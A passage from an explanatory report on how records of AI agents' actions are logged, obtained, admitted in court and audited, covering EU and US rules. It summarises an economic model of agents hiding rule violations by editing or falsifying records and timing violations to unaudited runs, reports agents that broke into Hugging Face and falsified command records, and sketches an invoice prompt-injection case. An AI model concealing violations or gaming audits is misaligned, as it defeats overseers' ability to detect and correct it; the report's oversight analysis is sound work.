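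Technical standards could specify the details. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and the European prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, were still drafts in 2025. The European Union cited the delay in preparing standards as one reason for changing the AI Act.

None of the three articles requires hashes, signatures or any other tamper evidence. Rules for other records come closer. American brokers must keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system that tracks every change, but neither option requires cryptography. The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures, instead encourages the use of a "qualified electronic ledger", which a supervised company must run, by having courts presume that its records are intact and in the right order. An operator's own witnessed log wouldn't get that presumption, however good its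 proofs were.

### Who can obtain it?

The July regulation gives the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, the power to demand access to an AI system and order a company to retain data. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems made by the developer of the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems. An order to retain data can't recover a context that the harness has already discarded, and these powers don't give the furniture maker or the timber supplier any right to the records.

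The furniture maker could have negotiated such a right in its contract. Otherwise, it might have to sue. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have preserved. If the party meant to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to that party. But the rule covers only records that once existed, so an operator that never saved the context may be safer than one that saved everything and deleted one note.

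The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it has, and presumes the product was defective if the company refuses. This gives companies a strong incentive to hand over a record, though again not to create one. The directive compensates individuals for injury, property damage and lost data, so the furniture maker couldn't use it to recover a business payment.

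Even a party with a right to the evidence may have to ask several companies for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, warns that the agents' planning is spread over many contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for model providers to disclose evidence to outsiders.

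### Will a court accept it?

In American federal courts, a party has to show that a piece of evidence is what the party claims it is. This once often required a witness to explain in person how a computer had produced a record. Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify this in writing:

- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces accurate results. The operator's engineer could certify how the harness writes its log entries.
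- Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. An expert could certify that a copy of the supplier's email has the same hash as the original file.

The rules don't require a transparency log, but a log would strengthen both certificates. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not when either existed. If the operator had edited the email on Thursday and an expert had copied it on Friday, the hashes would still match. An inclusion proof under Monday's witnessed checkpoint would rule out such an edit.

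Even after the court accepts the entry as genuine, the parties can still argue about everything else. The official committee note on Rule 902(13) gives the example of a certified printout of a web page that contains a defamatory statement. The defendant can accept the printout as genuine and still deny having posted the statement. Similarly, the operator could accept the log entry as genuine and still deny that the saved note came from its software.

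The rule against hearsay also limits what the email can prove. It generally prevents a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. The furniture maker could use the email to show what the agent received, but not that the supplier had changed banks. An investigator's reruns would raise further questions about method. In August 2025, the federal courts' rule-makers published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the standard for expert testimony.

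### Which duty did anyone break?

If the contract required a phone call before any payment to a new account, the furniture maker hardly needs the context record, because the action record and the phone log would show that nobody called. If the contract only required "reasonable care", the context record is much more useful. It would show that the harness loaded a saved note together with the operator's instructions, which a court might consider careless. It would also show that the false number appeared on the supplier's website, which could shift some blame to the supplier.

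A context record leaves out the decisions people made before the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record that links technical events, such as training, testing and deployment, with approvals and waivers. In the invoice example, this record could name the person who let the agent pay €50,000 without asking anyone and the person who approved the handling of saved notes. A court deciding who was careless might learn more from those two names than from the email.

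A log helps when companies blame each other. If the operator, the bank and the email provider have each logged their part of the payment, they can stop arguing about what the email contained and settle sooner. The risk of being caught also deters anyone from rewriting old entries.

But a detailed record can lead people to blame the wrong party. Monday's entry identifies the customer's request and the supplier's email but lists the model provider's instructions only as "unknown". People would therefore question the furniture maker and the supplier, but not the provider.

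Courts can also trust a computer record too much. British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran Post Office branches, largely on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. English law presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it didn't. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at its maker, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024. A witnessed log could have exposed changes to old entries, but it would also have preserved the false shortfalls, and a jury might have found them even more convincing.

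A company can also get credit for having the right paperwork even if its records are incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes measurements by a company that records the contents of public web addresses. The company excluded 82 of 3,413 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of those, the software stopped reading exactly at its size limit. A hash of half a page would still pass every cryptographic test, so those tests can't show that text is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each record state whether the reading finished, which items it was meant to cover and what it left out.

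The most serious problem is probably that operators would record less, since leaving content recording off avoids creating awkward evidence. To prevent this, a contract or regulation would have to make a missing record at least as bad for the operator as an embarrassing one.

### Why more audits can lead to more concealment

Agents might hide things too. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model of when random audits would deter an agent from breaking its rules. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into concealing the unauthorised one, for example by rewriting a command history. Concealment lowers the agent's payoff but makes an audit less likely to find the violation. The company that trains the agent commits to random audits in advance, and the agent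 knows how likely an audit is. The company also sets the size of the penalty, because it writes the agent's training objective.

Suppose that a violation is worth 10 points to the agent, the penalty is 20 points, and following the rules earns 0. These numbers are invented:

| What the agent does after the violation | Cost to the agent | Chance that an audit finds it | Expected points with 10% audits | Expected points with 20% audits |
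|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 0 | 100% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Edits the command history | 2 | 40% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Falsifies every record it can reach | 6 | 10% | 3.8 | 3.6 |

When audits rise from 10% to 20%, the agent's best option changes from hiding nothing to editing the history, and the company's chance of catching it falls from 10% to 8% (20% × 40%). The extra audits still help somewhat, because an agent that stood to gain only 3 points would now follow the rules. But the remaining violations are harder to find, and a company that looked only at its catch rate might mistake the drop for an improvement.

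To deter the agent completely, the audit rate has to satisfy this condition for every way of hiding:

- audit rate ≥ (gain − cost of hiding) ÷ (chance that an audit finds it × penalty)

The last row of the table is the hardest to satisfy. It would require an impossible audit rate of 200% with a penalty of 20, but only 1% with a penalty of 4,000. If the agent could erase all the evidence for less than it gains, audits would never find the violation, and no penalty or audit rate would deter it. If the agent couldn't alter or erase any evidence, every audit would find the violation, and a penalty of 1,000 with a 1% audit rate would be enough. This is the best economic argument for keeping the log where the agent can't alter or erase it.

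Durable evidence isn't enough if the agent can find out in advance which runs the company will audit, because it can then break the rules only in the others. If finding out lowers its payoff by 2 points, the agent expects to gain 10 × (1 − audit rate) − 2, so the company would have to audit at least 80% of runs to deter it, however large the penalty. The company could avoid this by choosing which runs to audit after the agent has acted and a witnessed log has fixed the records.

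Gans and Holden apply their model to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some of those agents developed ways to falsify records of their commands because they expected a check that didn't exist. The evidence of the main violation survived anyway. Under the model, the problems were instead that an agent could lose no more than its credit for the task, and that the grading method was fixed in advance and worth learning about. Many of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so stopping honestly would have earned no credit. Giving credit for stopping would have made breaking the rules less attractive.

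This is all theory, and the paper notes that a penalty written into an agent's objective need not change how it ranks its actions. Companies also differ from agents in the model, because their wealth limits how large a penalty can be. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives a rule for how large the penalty must be to deter a party that pays it if an audit catches it and keeps the gain otherwise. If an operator gains €10,000 by hiding a bad record and an auditor checks 10% of its records, the penalty has to be at least €90,000. At 5%, it has to be €190,000. If the operator can secretly draw the 10% sample five times and submit the one it likes best, the penalty has to be almost €1 billion. The auditor therefore has to control or verify the draw.

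### Who could insist on a log, and who would read it?

Four groups could make operators keep a context record:

| Who could require it | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Fines and orders to disclose or keep data | The EU's logging duties haven't started and cover only high-risk systems |
| Customers | Terms in the contract | A small customer may have to accept the operator's terms |
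| Insurers | Refusing cover, or refusing to pay without a record | They act mostly after a loss, and operators' records are hard to compare |
| Platforms, such as banks and payment services | Rejecting payments that have no inclusion proof | A competitor may accept them |

Large customers are probably best placed to start. A contract can name the log, its witnesses and an outside custodian for the texts, and can make the operator pay if a record is missing. It can also require the phone call, so that there is a clear duty to check the record against. But the timber supplier would benefit only if the customer chose to share the evidence.

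Somebody also has to read the records, and who pays that person matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor uses the same technology as the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. An audit's overall grade is its lowest score. They apply this to an agent that checks invoices, and calculate how often different auditors would find and report a problem that the agent had missed:

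| Auditor | Records | Prompt injection suppresses a warning | Operator rewrites the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team using the same family of AI models | Ordinary logs | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm using the same family of AI models | Witnessed log | 8.9% | 90% |
| Outside firm using different technology | Witnessed log from attested software | 77.3% | 90% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator, using different technology | Witnessed log from attested software | 85.9% | 100% |

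These percentages follow from the researchers' assumptions, not from measurements of real audits. They illustrate that rewriting a witnessed log is easy to detect, but that an auditor whose AI model has the same blind spots as the agent will still miss most prompt injections.

Reading the records is also expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in involved about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million fragments of files from the agents' message board. METR used AI to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000. Although METR was an independent investigator, it depended on OpenAI, the company under investigation, for the capacity to read the evidence, and had to ask several times for more, from 40 million tokens a minute at first to 400 million at the end.

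Cheaper automatic monitoring can flag more runs than people have time to review. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) use an economic model to show that a regulator's partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence. If an AI monitor checked a million runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 42 full-time reviewers. The false-alarm rate can therefore matter as much as the number of real violations the monitor finds.

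### Reporting incidents without waiting for a lawsuit

A duty to report incidents could reveal records before anyone sues. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start of this duty, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it may have little effect before then. The duty covers only incidents that cause harm, so a flaw like EchoLeak, which did no known harm, would not count. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed reporting commitments, but they apply only to developers of the most powerful models, not to operators that use them.

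A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't make the company look for incidents. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) argues that OpenAI was responsible for telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach once it knew. A 15-day limit would have roughly halved the month OpenAI took to do so, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner.

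Pustozerova and colleagues want reports on compromised agents to cover the context, reads and writes to memory, the tools the agent used, and who delegated the task to whom. They suggest that standard reports use fixed categories instead of free text, which can reveal private details. They also point to European aviation, where companies and staff must report certain safety events and can report others voluntarily. The rules require names to be removed from reports and generally protect people who report honest mistakes. Similar rules for AI agents could weaken operators' incentive to record less, since they would have less to fear from their own evidence. The report could also include the hash of the affected run for a later investigator to check.
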